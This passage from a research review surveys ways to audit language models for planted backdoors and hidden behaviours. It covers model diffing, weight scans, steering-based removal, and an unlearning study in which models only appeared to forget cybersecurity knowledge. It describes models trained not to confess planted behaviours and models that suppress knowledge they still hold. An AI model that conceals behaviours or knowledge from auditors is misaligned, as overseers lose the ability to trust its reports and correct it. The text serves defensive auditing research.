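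Other methods compare whole models instead of neurons. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses finetuning to match the activations of two related models, then looks for topics on which they still differ. One test used a version of Llama 2 with a backdoor that disables refusals. Of 518 groups of prompts, requests for cyberattack methods stood out most, at 5.8 standard deviations above the average, and requests about weapons and explosives also ranked near the top. This suggests that someone tampered with the model's refusals, but it doesn't reveal the exact trigger. The two models would probably have differed somewhat on these topics anyway, because they had been trained separately from the same base model.

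The method can get closer to identifying the trigger when the trigger is a topic. In a model that reacts to people expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, the prompts that stood out were about Harry Potter and about obsessions with fictional franchises.

Results also depend on how the model learned the behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tried two methods on 56 test models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, all trained not to confess. One method did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but it barely beat the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. So an auditor who finds nothing can't conclude much without knowing how an attacker might have trained the model.

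Comparisons of this kind can also help detect inputs that trigger a backdoor. *Watch the Weights* (2025) decomposes the weight difference between a finetuned model and its base into its main directions, which correspond to newly learned behaviours. It then monitors whether the model's activations line up with those directions. On models with backdoors that bypass safety training, this stopped up to 100% of attacks without requiring the defender to know the trigger.

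All these comparisons need a suitable reference model. Gaperon's developers planted the triggers during pretraining, so there is no earlier clean version to compare it with. Some methods need no reference model. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, reports a scan of model weights that flagged 91.4% of tampered models but also 9.7% of clean ones. On a site with thousands of models, that would mean many false alarms.

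### Removing a backdoor or hiding it

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. They steered along the direction of a probe from a known method for detecting sleeper agents, a kind of backdoored model. The method builds the probe from a few general questions, without needing the trigger. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

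A direction built from the trigger worked better, as in Gaperon, but a user who downloads a suspicious model doesn't have the trigger. The failed attempt is further evidence that a direction can be useful for detecting something but not for changing it, so it doesn't show that the probe is a bad detector. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a repaired model also needs to be tested on free text.

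Training can also appear to remove something that is still there. Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. Some unlearned models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, which is what guessing would give. But when the researchers removed the option letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

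The models hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some, cybersecurity text acted like a trigger and disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test had this effect. In others, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and the model suppressed it just before the output. Neurons that are active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times stronger in these models, or hundreds of times stronger with one method.

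Interventions brought some of the knowledge back. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put some suppressed answers back in first place. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction along which cybersecurity questions had shifted the activations. The right answer then ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

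The same problem could affect backdoor removal, although the comparison is loose because nobody set out to plant a trigger in this case and the "trigger" is a whole subject. If a defender retrains a model until a known trigger stops working, the training may have weakened the path from trigger to output, or it may have added something that blocks the output and leaves the rest of the path in place. The attack success rate would be low either way. A better test would be to check whether the signal still appears in the residual stream after the trigger, and whether restoring a few neurons brings the behaviour back.
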